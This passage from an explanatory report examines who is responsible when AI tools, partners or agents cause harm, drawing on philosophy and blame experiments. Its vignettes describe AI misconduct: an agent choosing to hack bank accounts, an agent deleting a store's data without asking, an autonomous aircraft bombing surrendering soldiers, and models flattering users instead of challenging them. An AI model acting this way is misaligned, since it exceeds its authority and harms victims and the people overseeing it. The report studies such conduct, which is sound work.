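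Dell'Acqua and colleagues try to estimate how much of the gain came from AI standing in for a teammate. AI improved solo work by 0.37 but the work of pairs by only about 0.15. They reason that the 0.15, or 40 percent of the solo gain, reflects help that pairs can also use, and that the other 60 percent replaces what a colleague would have provided. They call this split indicative rather than causal, but even that may be too strong, because the 0.15 was not statistically significant and pairs might have gained less for other reasons, such as the effort of coordinating with both a person and a machine.

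The AI groups also received an extra hour of training in using the system. Procter & Gamble gave money to Harvard Business School's AI institute during the study, and four of the paper's authors work for the company. But the experiment was preregistered, which limited the researchers' freedom to choose favourable analyses of performance afterwards. The gains might be larger now, since the models of 2024 were much weaker.

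Everyone produced five ideas and chose one to develop, and people with AI were worse at choosing. They picked their best idea about 37 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for pairs without AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI tends to affirm what people say, whereas human teammates disagree. A model can therefore be very responsive and still fail to challenge people as a good partner does. The final solutions were still better with AI because the ideas were better to begin with.

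In the experiment, AI helped most with coming up with ideas, and people still had an advantage in judging them. The computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider imagined almost the reverse in 1960. As Margaryan recounts, he expected people to set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work.

Not everyone with AI worked in partnership with it. Many participants kept more than 75 percent of the AI's text in their final solution, while some kept none and used it only to brainstorm or to check their work. Those who kept most of the text might have questioned and redirected the AI for hours, or pasted in its first answer. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which analysed 250,000 conversations, similarly concludes that the relationship between a person and an AI depends on how the person behaves and is not fixed by the task. A person who just accepts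 an AI's decisions has not made them jointly with it, even if the result is as good as a pair's.

### Contributing like a partner and answering like one

The experiment would not persuade Margaryan or Shneiderman, nor should it, because matching a pair's output doesn't make something a teammate. A spreadsheet can let one bookkeeper do the work of two, but that doesn't make it a colleague. Evans and colleagues' argument about status also gives Procter & Gamble no reason to doubt that its staff had better ideas with AI. One side is mostly asking whether AI can contribute what a partner contributes, and the other whether it can answer for the work as a partner would.

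Answering for work involves giving reasons, making amends and bearing sanctions. If the funder asks where the figure of 412 came from, a model can produce an explanation, but it generates that explanation after the fact and may not describe how the figure got into the report. It can correct the figure and draft an apology, but it has no money to repay the grant. The charity can stop using the model and the developer can retrain it. These steps might prevent the next mistake, but it is doubtful that either would penalize the model the way losing a job penalizes a person.

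Some defenders of human-machine partnership accept this division. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, writing about self-driving cars and military robots, argues that such machines exercise a kind of agency, but in collaboration with people who initiate, supervise and manage what they do. He holds the people responsible for the partnership because they have authority over it. Their role resembles that of the father with his four-year-old. This account works well for the partner version of the grant report, where the employee can change every line. It works less well if the supervisor can't see what the system is doing and so can't exercise that authority effectively.

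The philosopher Christian List goes further by comparing AI systems with organisations. Some groups seem to have views of their own. Suppose a charity's three trustees will send a report only if its figures are right and its text is clear. One trustee accepts both, one accepts only the figures and one accepts only the text. If they vote on each question separately, both pass by two to one and the report goes out, even though two of the three would have voted against sending it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It suggests that a group's decision can't always be reduced to its members' opinions, and that a well-organised group can itself be an agent.

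List argues that if corporations can be responsible agents without being human, AI systems might also qualify, but they would have to be able to recognise and respond to moral considerations, not just pursue goals. Where they can't, List suggests that high-stakes use should require an arrangement that makes someone else liable.

A charity can answer for a false report because it has a director who can explain what happened, money to repay the grant and a legal identity that lasts from one year to the next. An employee and a model drafting a report together in a chat window have none of these as a pair. If the charity makes the model part of its normal reporting procedure, the charity answers for the report, and the model affects its decisions without having to be a member of it.

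The employee and the model can share the work, and both can be among the causes of the error, even though the model can't answer for it. She may also be less to blame, because the model's plausible draft gave her less reason to check. But the blame she is spared does not have to go to the model. If a gust of wind helps to knock over a badly placed ladder, the painter may be less at fault than if the ladder had fallen on a calm day, but the wind is not at fault. The funder is still owed an explanation and perhaps its money back, and only people or organisations can provide them.

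## Does more autonomy leave no one responsible, or the wrong person?

When the AI agent filed the charity's grant report, neither the employee nor her director could see that the figure of 412 was false. Nor could the developer's engineers, who had never heard of the charity. If people deserve blame only for what they could control and foresee, perhaps nobody deserves it here. The funder still has good reason to want someone to answer for the error, and philosophers call this mismatch a responsibility gap.

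### The argument for a gap

The idea comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts with how people usually assign responsibility for machines. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. By describing what a machine will do, an instruction manual gives the operator control over it, and responsibility comes with that control. Sometimes nobody is responsible and society bears the loss, as when a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole.

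Matthias argues that machines that learn don't fit this arrangement. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation, because its behaviour depends partly on what it learns in use.
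3. The operator can't do so either. No manual can describe behaviour that the maker could not predict, and the machine may be too fast or too well informed for anyone to supervise.
4. The machine cannot take on the responsibility itself.
5. Society cannot do without such machines.

So some harms will occur that no one can justly be held responsible for. Matthias doesn't defend the fourth step at length because he is mainly interested in the people involved.

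One of his examples is an office lift that learns from its users' movements. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so occasional errors are part of how it works rather than a defect. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimize waiting times, but not that it will arrive for this executive on this day.

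Unlike the lift, a language model usually doesn't keep learning after its release. Its developer later replaces it with another model. The second step therefore needs a different basis in the case of the grant report, and Matthias provides one. People cannot read off what a neural network has learned, so they have to test it and watch what it does. The developer might know that its model sometimes confuses two columns of a spreadsheet but be unable to tell that it would do so for this charity.

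*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes a related argument about autonomous weapons. Suppose an aircraft controlled by AI bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not mistaken its target, but may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. But the programmers could not fully predict what the weapon would do, the commanding officer's orders did not determine its choice, and it makes no sense to punish a machine that cannot suffer.

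Sparrow also argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that otherwise the enemy is treated "like vermin". He concludes that it would be unethical to use autonomous weapons. Matthias, by contrast, expects people to go on using learning machines and wants morality and law to adapt. A false grant report matters much less than a war crime, so even if no one could be held responsible for it, that alone would not show that charities should stop using agents.

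Sparrow also means something more demanding by "autonomy". The weapons he discusses would act on something like their own beliefs and values, and he thinks missiles that merely find their own way to a target raise no new ethical questions. An agent that files reports unattended is highly autonomous in the sense used so far, because it is designed to work without its user. But that doesn't show that it has aims of its own that might displace the responsibility of the people who set it up.

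### Four kinds of gap

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias describes only one of several gaps. It does not sort the gaps by the AI system's role, but the grant report suggests how the gaps and roles are related.

| Gap | What is missing | Roles that threaten to create it |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | Mainly agents |
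| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to others | Partners and agents, and tools that are hard to understand |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain public decisions to citizens | Any role, if a public body uses the system |
| Active responsibility | People who see that they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | Any role, though different people may neglect the duty |

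The culpability gap is the one that grows most clearly as an AI system gains autonomy. The employee has less chance to catch the error when the system is a partner than when it is a tool, and no chance when it is an agent that files the report by itself.

Moral accountability depends more on whether people understand the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who uses AI to make a diagnosis and can't tell the patient the reasons for it. The doctor might make every final decision and still be unable to explain them, so this gap in accountability can appear even when an AI system has very little autonomy. In the partner version of the grant report, the employee can explain why she cut a section, but she may not know why the draft uses the number 412.

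Governments and other public bodies have a duty to answer to the public. When a government automates decisions about welfare benefits, some of the power to decide moves from local case workers to programmers and data analysts. Many of them work for private companies, which do not answer to citizens and may refuse to disclose how their systems work. A local council using the same model as the charity would have a duty to answer to the public, although the charity does not.

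The gap in active responsibility concerns what people do before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that reducing their harms is not her job. A developer that calls its system a tool may likewise assume that users will catch every mistake. The user of an agent may assume that the developer has taken care of safety.

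Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that many of these problems are older than AI. In a large company or government department, many people may each contribute a little to a bad outcome that none of them could have predicted or prevented alone. This "problem of many hands" can create a responsibility gap even without AI, and AI can make it worse by adding participants and making the process harder to understand.

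### Replies to the argument

Unpredictability does not by itself excuse anyone. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, imagines someone who uses a device that runs on a randomising algorithm, knowing it is dangerous and that they can't control it. That person is responsible for the harm it does because they chose to use it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say the same of a trained military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon that kills civilians. This reply challenges the second and third steps of Matthias's argument, because people who cannot control what a machine does may still control whether to use it.

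Matthias partly anticipates the reply. He accepts in a footnote that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly warning of the dangers, but adds that there may have been no safe alternative. This relies on the fifth step, that society cannot do without these machines. That step is more plausible for exploring Mars than for filing grant reports, because the charity could have asked someone to read the report first.

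If the charity had tested the agent carefully, though, and found that it made fewer errors than the staff, then letting it file reports was a reasonable choice, and perhaps nobody deserves blame for the 412. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think society can accept some cases like this, as it does when a bridge collapses although everyone took reasonable precautions. They would require the risk of failure to be as low as technologically feasible.

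Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable but doubt that this standard identifies which ones. Engineers have established ways to decide what counts as reasonable care for a bridge, but people are still arguing about what it means for AI. If technical experts set the standard alone, they may honestly conclude that they did enough when the rest of society would disagree. For the grant report, it would matter whether the funder had any say in how many false figures were acceptable.

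Nyholm's main reply is that people are responsible for the machines they supervise. He compares this with an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but that does not make the adult less responsible, because the adult started and supervised the robbery.

The comparison is less helpful for mistakes, because the adult meant to rob the bank and nobody at the charity meant to file a false report. A closer comparison is another of Nyholm's examples, in which a parent tells a small child to rake leaves and watches to make sure the child does it properly. Suppose the child breaks a neighbour's window with the rake. The parent should probably apologise and pay for the window, but whether they are to blame depends on how closely they should have been watching. A supervisor has duties, and blame depends on how well the supervisor carried them out.

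It can also be hard to say who the supervisor is. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in February 2016, Google accepted some responsibility. After a fatal crash that May involving a Tesla in autopilot mode, Tesla said the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks each position can make sense, depending on whether the driver or the company's engineers were supervising the car. He suggests asking who could stop the machine, who was best placed to observe it, whose preferences it followed and who understood how it worked. In the grant report example, the employee could have stopped the agent, but the developer understands it better, and the charity decided what it could access. Nyholm accepts that there could be a gap in responsibility if people lost control of a machine entirely.

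*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) rejects the premise that technology has created a responsibility gap. Pessimists, who want to restrict or stop the use of AI because of the gap, and optimists, who want to bridge it, both accept that premise. The problem of many hands gives Tigard's doubts some support, since people had trouble locating responsibility long before machines could learn. But the problem can still get worse. A charity that used to have one person filing reports may now depend on a developer, a software platform and an agent, and its funder will find it harder to learn what went wrong.

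Oimann and Tollon (2024) argue that researchers in this dispute often talk past each other because they do not spell out their assumptions about what responsibility is. Not everyone who accepts that there are responsibility gaps wants to close them. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher argues that some gaps are welcome, and that making them possible is an advantage of autonomous machines. The title refers to choices in which every option has a serious moral cost, unlike the choice between the enrolment column and the completion column.

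### Too many people to hold responsible

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that many people are responsible when AI does harm, which is almost the opposite of Matthias's conclusion. Kiener starts from a famous case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be appalling for him to shrug and say the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes the family an answer, even if he can only tell them that he took care and could not have prevented it.

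Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability". It applies to anyone who

- caused a harm or contributed to it, and
- had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

Neither condition requires fault, control over the outcome or the ability to foresee it. Kiener therefore rejects the first step of Matthias's argument, at least for this kind of responsibility, which is closer to what this report has called accountability than to blame.

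Kiener gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol designed its software, which mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, had fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and neither person was at fault. Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. Testers, regulators and interface designers may be answerable too if their work contributed. If Carol had only built a faulty backup system that never came into operation, she would not be answerable, because she would not have helped to cause the crash.

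Demanding answers from everyone who contributed isn't feasible, but picking out a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that someone in a suitable position could volunteer to answer, so that others could fairly hold that person responsible. For example, the charity could announce in advance that its director will answer for every report an agent files.

Kiener's view does not show that anyone is to blame, so a defender of Matthias could say that the culpability gap remains. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for harms, it is unclear why blame would also be needed, unless the answers reveal a fault. That may satisfy a funder who wants an apology and a correction, but it is less convincing if the funder wants to know why the report used the wrong column. Strict answerability doesn't require a detailed explanation, so an engineer could acknowledge a part in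 the error without being able to explain it, and the same could be true of everyone else who owes the funder an answer.

### Meaningful human control

Many researchers hope to prevent responsibility gaps by keeping AI under "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons and has several definitions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use a 2018 account by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which sets two conditions that apply to the whole arrangement of people, machines and organisations.

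The first condition, **tracking**, requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. In the agent version of the grant report, the system responded to the employee's wish to file by Friday, but not to the funder's reason for requesting the report, which was to learn how many children had finished the course. The machine doesn't have to understand that reason. A staff member could have made the arrangement respond to it by comparing the figure with the attendance records.

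The second condition, **tracing**, requires at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system to know enough about what it can and can't do. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour, and be capable of fulfilling that responsibility. If a developer knows that its model confuses columns but does nothing about it, while the employee is willing to check the columns but doesn't know about the problem, neither meets the condition.

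Meaningful human control in this sense is different from having a person approve each step. An employee who clicks "submit" without seeing the figures controls whether the report goes out, but she may not know enough to satisfy the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a self-driving car could be under meaningful human control with nobody supervising it if it drives on a dedicated lane with readable signs, because its surroundings are predictable enough. A system that reprograms itself in unpredictable ways might not be under such control. Higher autonomy therefore makes the conditions harder to meet, but not impossible.

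The account does not fully define which reasons are "relevant". The employee wants to save time, the charity wants to look successful and the funder wants the truth, but tracking provides no way to decide whose reasons should take priority. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe their proposal as a sketch that needs further work. It is more useful for finding people whom an investigation might overlook than for deciding how much blame each deserves.

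### When the wrong person takes the blame

People who worry that no one will be held responsible for an automated system's failure may blame whoever was closest to it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, this person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it.

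One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. The plane then stalled. Much of the news coverage blamed the pilots. Elish points out that automation had given pilots less practice at flying by hand, and then returned control to them at one of the hardest moments. The pilots made serious mistakes, but the system's design had made those mistakes more likely.

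Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a more recent crash, in which an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 after its sensing system failed. Prosecutors later charged the human operator on board over the death. She was in a position to intervene, so she may well deserve some blame. But Uber had decided to test unfinished technology on public roads, and Arizona's authorities had allowed the tests because they wanted to attract technology companies. These decisions matter under the tracking condition because the car's presence on that road reflected Uber's and Arizona's goals as well as the operator's. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Uber and the authorities also share some moral blame and owe the public an explanation.

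A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone call for different remedies. In a gap, nobody deserves blame, so someone may have to take on a duty to answer for what happened. A crumple zone puts the blame on the wrong person, and it has to move to the people who had more control. Tesla's statement that the customer is "always in control and responsible" leaves no gap, but it would create a crumple zone if customers could not realistically stay alert enough to take over. Experiments are needed to find out how people actually assign blame in such cases, and the law may assign liability differently.

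### Explaining a decision made by a system

Workers sometimes also have to answer for an AI system when nothing has obviously gone wrong. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who regularly used AI systems at work. Six were doctors, five worked in banking, and the other five had jobs ranging from restaurant-chain crew member to recruiting director. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and took place at the person's workplace, where they also demonstrated the system.

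Lee and colleagues found AI in three roles:

- **Assistant.** In healthcare, systems suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies in scans. The doctors made the final decisions and answered for them.
- **Arbiter.** In banking, automated underwriting systems approved or denied loans. The staff had to explain the results to customers.
- **Manager.** In the remaining workplaces, systems assigned shifts and tasks or made recommendations that people were expected to follow.

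These roles describe who has the authority to decide within an organisation, so they do not exactly match tool, partner and agent. An assistant could be a tool or a partner. An arbiter may not be an AI agent, since it can approve or reject an application without choosing its own steps. The study's definition of AI includes systems that follow fixed rules, and the study does not describe any of the systems as generative AI.

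The bankers' position illustrates what Lee and colleagues call **accountability-authority asymmetry**, in which a worker remains accountable for an outcome after some or all of the authority over it has moved to an AI system. One banker said of rejected customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He could not explain why and could only apologise. The system gave him answers such as "no" and "refer with caution", which did not show what a customer could change before reapplying.

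Two branch managers described applicants who had gone bankrupt because of a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. In their professional judgment, the system's decision did not fully reflect these circumstances, but they had little opportunity to add the missing context or change the result. One of them said the system now did what the staff used to do, only faster and in larger quantities. The staff had lost the authority to decide but still talked with the customers.

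This is related to a moral crumple zone, but the banker has to explain the decision without necessarily being blamed for it. A customer may understand that the banker did not make the decision and still expect an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would recognise this as a gap in moral accountability, since the banker has to give reasons but doesn't have them.

The asymmetry was less obvious when AI acted as a manager, because workers could sometimes ignore the system. The recruiting director said that his team usually followed its recommendation and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". He was formally free to decide, but in practice he had to justify himself only if he disagreed with the system, which gave him a reason to go along with it. An organisation could describe such a system as a decision-support tool, and even set it to require human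 approval, while its staff treated the output as an instruction.

The interviews are good evidence that such arrangements exist, but not of how common they are. Only five people described the arbiter role, and only one had the title of loan officer. Each role also came mainly from one line of work, with all the assistants in healthcare and all the arbiters in banking. The bankers may have needed explanations for customers because the system made the decisions, because lending requires such explanations, or both. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They did not interview customers, the systems' designers or the people who chose to introduce the systems, any of whom might have described the division of authority differently.

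Even so, the bankers' case shows that a worker can lose authority to a system with very little autonomy. The charity's employee could end up in a similar position if her employer required her to use the agent, let it file reports unattended and gave the funder her phone number. If the funder called about the 412, she would have to explain a figure she had not chosen in a report she had no chance to stop. The charity could avoid this by letting her hold reports back until she has checked them, or by having the funder call the manager who decided that they did not need checking.

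## Whom do people blame when an AI system causes harm?

A funder that discovers a false figure in a grant report will probably blame somebody. An employee can lose her job as a result, and in a lawsuit a jury's view of who was at fault helps determine who pays. Psychologists study blame by giving groups of people short stories about a harm, changing a detail between groups and comparing the answers. These experiments show whom people blame, but that person may not be the one responsible.

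### Calling the system a tool or an agent

In October 2018, the auction house Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, over 40 times its estimate, after advertising it as the creation of an algorithm. A Paris collective called Obvious had selected, printed and marketed the picture. It had apparently adapted code by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist who received none of the money. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments based on the case.

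In the first experiment, people read about an AI system that made art and rated how responsible each party was for the result. Those who saw the system as more human-like than the median participant did gave it an average responsibility rating of 4.75, compared with 3.03 from the rest. Because this is only a correlation, the second experiment, with about 320 people, varied how the system was described. One group read about a tool that a human artist used, and the other read about an AI artist that acted independently.

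When the AI was described as an agent, people assigned more responsibility to it and to the technologist who created the learning algorithm, and less to the artist. The artist's share also fell and the technologist's rose when people divided a $400,000 award or fine among the humans involved. Under both descriptions, the artist ranked as the most accountable person.

Timaite and Castelle suggested that a company might escape blame by persuading the public that its models are agents. In this experiment, however, when the AI was an agent, the technologist, who comes closest to such a company, received more responsibility and the user received less.

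But the agent version also described the AI as doing more by itself, so people may have been responding to its role in the work rather than to its label. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and they judged only one kind of AI art, at a time when few people had used a chatbot.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to testing wording alone. They had 718 US residents read several pages about either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. Some read passages that described the systems in human terms, for example saying that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". Others read plainer versions, which referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or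 deployer, and the AI by their responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours.

When Hou and colleagues combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on any of the three rankings. For language models alone, the evidence was inconclusive for the rankings of the user and the AI. To check that one reading session could change opinions at all, the researchers had another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The articles changed these people's opinions of AI's effect on society and of safety testing, but did not clearly change how they ranked responsibility. These rankings may therefore be hard to change with any text, which makes the lack of a wording effect less informative.

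The passages also described AI in general, whereas Epstein and colleagues described the particular system whose work people were judging. Calling the AI system a "writing tool" in the charity's handbook may have little effect on whom the funder blames. Learning that the system chose the figure and filed the report by itself could have a much larger effect.

### Who chose the harmful step

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) varied an AI system's part in a decision while keeping the wording of the scenario similar. Participants from the UK and the US read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after a user had talked to it about raising money for a political campaign.

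In one version, Brown told the AI to "generate money quickly by infiltrating accounts" at the bank. In another, he only asked it to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided to hack the bank. In a third, he mentioned his campaign without asking for anything, and the AI decided on its own to get money as a source of influence. About 160 people each read one version and rated the user's and the AI's blame on separate scales from 0 to 100.

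| Who decided what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal, and the AI chose the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

When Brown named the crime, the AI still found the bank's security flaws and worked out how to get past them, but people blamed him far more than the AI. This suggests that blame depended more on who chose the harmful step than on who planned most of the work.

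Carro and Lagnado found no significant difference in how much people blamed the AI when it chose only the hacking and when it chose the goal as well, though scales of autonomy might suggest that blame would rise again. Nor did people differ significantly in how far they thought the AI had caused the harm (79.5 when it chose only the hacking, and 78.2 when it chose both). With just over 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small difference. Brown's blame stayed near 50 even when all he had done was talk about his plans.

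Next, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Another 160 people took part. The table shows the average blame for each party, including the earlier results.

| Instruction and role | Human in this role | AI in this role |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an order to hack the bank | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Obeyed the order | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Gave an instruction only to make money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
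| Decided to hack the bank | 93.9 | 73.8 |

Participants blamed the human more than the AI in every role. The gap was largest for obeying an order, perhaps because they assumed that Brown could have refused and the AI could not. The study did not measure how free participants thought each party was, so this explanation is a guess.

Another experiment added the AI's developer to the story. In the version where the AI chose the hacking, the developer had not tested security adequately. Brown had gone shopping and left the system unattended, although the developer expected users to watch it. People gave the developer 82 points of blame, the AI 68 and Brown 36. Brown had received 50 in the story without the developer, so his blame fell even though the new story gave people another reason to criticise him. The AI's blame did not change significantly.

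The fall in Brown's blame was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044) and came from comparing people recruited for separate experiments. When Brown had ordered the hacking, the developer's presence made no significant difference to his blame. So a careless developer's involvement may somewhat reduce the blame people place on an unwitting user, but there is no sign that it does so for a user who ordered the hacking.

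Brown's blame fell further, to 28, when the story described the AI as a language model that planned the hacking and a separate program that carried it out. This version added no new person or company. If the result holds more generally, a detailed technical account of an incident could make the user look less blameworthy even if it contains no information about what the user did.

Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to the responsibility gap, since people still blamed humans for what an autonomous system did. But Matthias argued that there might be nobody who deserves blame, and an experiment on whom people do blame can't refute that. The developer in the story was also plainly careless. A more relevant experiment would test whether people still blame the developer and the user when both were careful. All of these experiments used one story about a serious crime, and people might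 judge an AI that misreads a spreadsheet differently.

### When nobody knows who made the mistake

The bank-hacking stories specify who decided what, but after a mistake at work, people often know only that a team made it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) studied such cases in four experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a colleague or an AI system. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, but not which member was at fault. Participants divided 100 points of responsibility between the employee and their teammate.

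Participants imagined being the employee in some versions and judged somebody else in others. The table shows the average number of points the employee received.

| Mistake | Who the employee was | Partner was a person | Partner was an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | Participant | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Falsified financial information | Someone else | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 |
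| Loans that clients could not repay | Participant | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Discriminatory lending, repeated | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| Discriminatory lending, repeated | Participant | 45.3 | 55.6 |

People held the employee more responsible in every case when the partner was an AI. The paper reports an increase of 7 to 14 points, but it gives two slightly different averages for the falsified information, and using the one in this table makes the largest increase 13. The effect appeared for both a minor filing error and discrimination. It also appeared when participants judged themselves and so had a reason to shift responsibility to the AI. These results don't establish whether people who work with AI actually feel more accountable and take more care.

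Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. In the experiment on falsified information and wrong file numbers, people thought the employee was freer to act than an AI partner, but they saw much less difference in freedom between two human colleagues. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which the AI partner raised the employee's responsibility.

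The analysis can't show that beliefs about autonomy caused people to assign responsibility as they did. Participants rated autonomy after dividing responsibility, and might have chosen ratings that justified their earlier answers. Other experiments in the series tested two alternative explanations. People thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not explain the effect, and neither did any threat to their self-worth from working with AI.

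The researchers did not preregister the studies, and the first result was fairly weak (p = 0.036), but the later results were much stronger and all in the same direction. All the stories were about bank loans, and participants only said how they would divide responsibility.

The experiments show that an AI partner increases a person's share of responsibility, but not that the larger share is unfair. According to Nyilasy and colleagues, participants should have divided responsibility evenly on average because they had no reason to favour either teammate. That is doubtful, because someone who thinks an AI cannot be responsible for anything could reasonably give all 100 points to the human. Participants also could not assign points to the bank or the developer. The employee would be a moral crumple zone if she had little control over the loans, but the stories do not describe how much control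 she had.

### When the AI can't be at fault

American law does not treat an AI system as a legal person, so a jury cannot assign it fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) investigates what happens to the blame that jurors would otherwise assign to the AI. In a preregistered experiment, 199 people in the United States acted as mock jurors, each judging two of four cases in which a victim lost $100,000.

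In one case, the owner of an electronics store shared a server with a neighbour who ran a restaurant. The neighbour gave an AI agent the password and asked it to fix the restaurant's slow website. The agent found that the server was full and deleted old data without asking, most of which belonged to the store. The store owner, who had ignored two emails recommending backups, sued both the neighbour and the company that had developed and deployed the agent.

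In another case, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system to get feedback. The company trained the system on the upload. Strangers later retrieved long excerpts and posted them online, and the author lost his book deal as a result. The other two cases involved a fake kidnapping and a weight-loss plan.

The jurors first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one. The AI received some fault in about 40 percent of judgments on the novel and 37 percent on the deleted data, compared with 16 percent on the kidnapping and 10 percent on the weight-loss plan. The researchers had written those last two stories so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm. One juror gave the agent 65 percent of the fault because it "deleted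 important business data without checking with anyone first". Jurors who saw everyday AI systems as more human-like were barely more likely to blame the AI.

The researchers then explained that the AI was not a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault among the other three parties. They use the term "blame leakage" for cases in which the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. Three jurors had started with the same division of fault for the leaked novel but revised it differently:

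| | Author (victim) | Deployer | Editor (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's entire share of the blame to the deployer. Juror C moved blame to the author and the editor, and left the deployer with less blame than before.

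Whether blame leaked in Juror B's answer depends on the standard used. If the deployer should absorb all of the AI's blame, as an employer might for an employee, then 8 points leaked to the author and the editor. But Juror B may have removed the AI and kept everyone else's fault in proportion. By that standard no blame leaked, because scaling 10, 40 and 35 up to a total of 100 gives about 12, 47 and 41, which are Juror B's figures.

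This is why Nguyen and colleagues report two very different estimates. Measured against the deployer absorbing everything, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had given the AI some fault, or 73 percent. Measured against proportional scaling, it leaked in 26 of 95, or 27 percent. (The second count leaves out two judgments in which the AI had received all the fault, since there was nothing to scale up.)

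The higher figure matters to anyone who thinks deployers should be responsible for everything their systems do. The lower one is better evidence that jurors shifted blame towards victims and users, rather than just reassigning the AI's share. Even that figure may include jurors who changed their minds for other reasons, because no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list. Both percentages exclude the many judgments that never blamed the AI. When those are included, the figures fall to about 18 and 7 percent of all valid judgments.

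### How the division of fault affects compensation

US states have different rules for turning percentages of fault into money. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate them with a $100,000 loss for which the victim is 1 percent at fault, a wealthy defendant 1 percent, and a poorer defendant 98 percent. They tested six rules, some about the victim's own fault and others about how much each defendant may have to pay.

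| Rule | What it does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence | Reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault | The victim can recover $99,000 |
| Contributory negligence | Gives nothing to a victim with any fault | The victim recovers nothing |
| Modified comparative negligence | Gives nothing to a victim with at least 50% of the fault | The victim can recover $99,000 |
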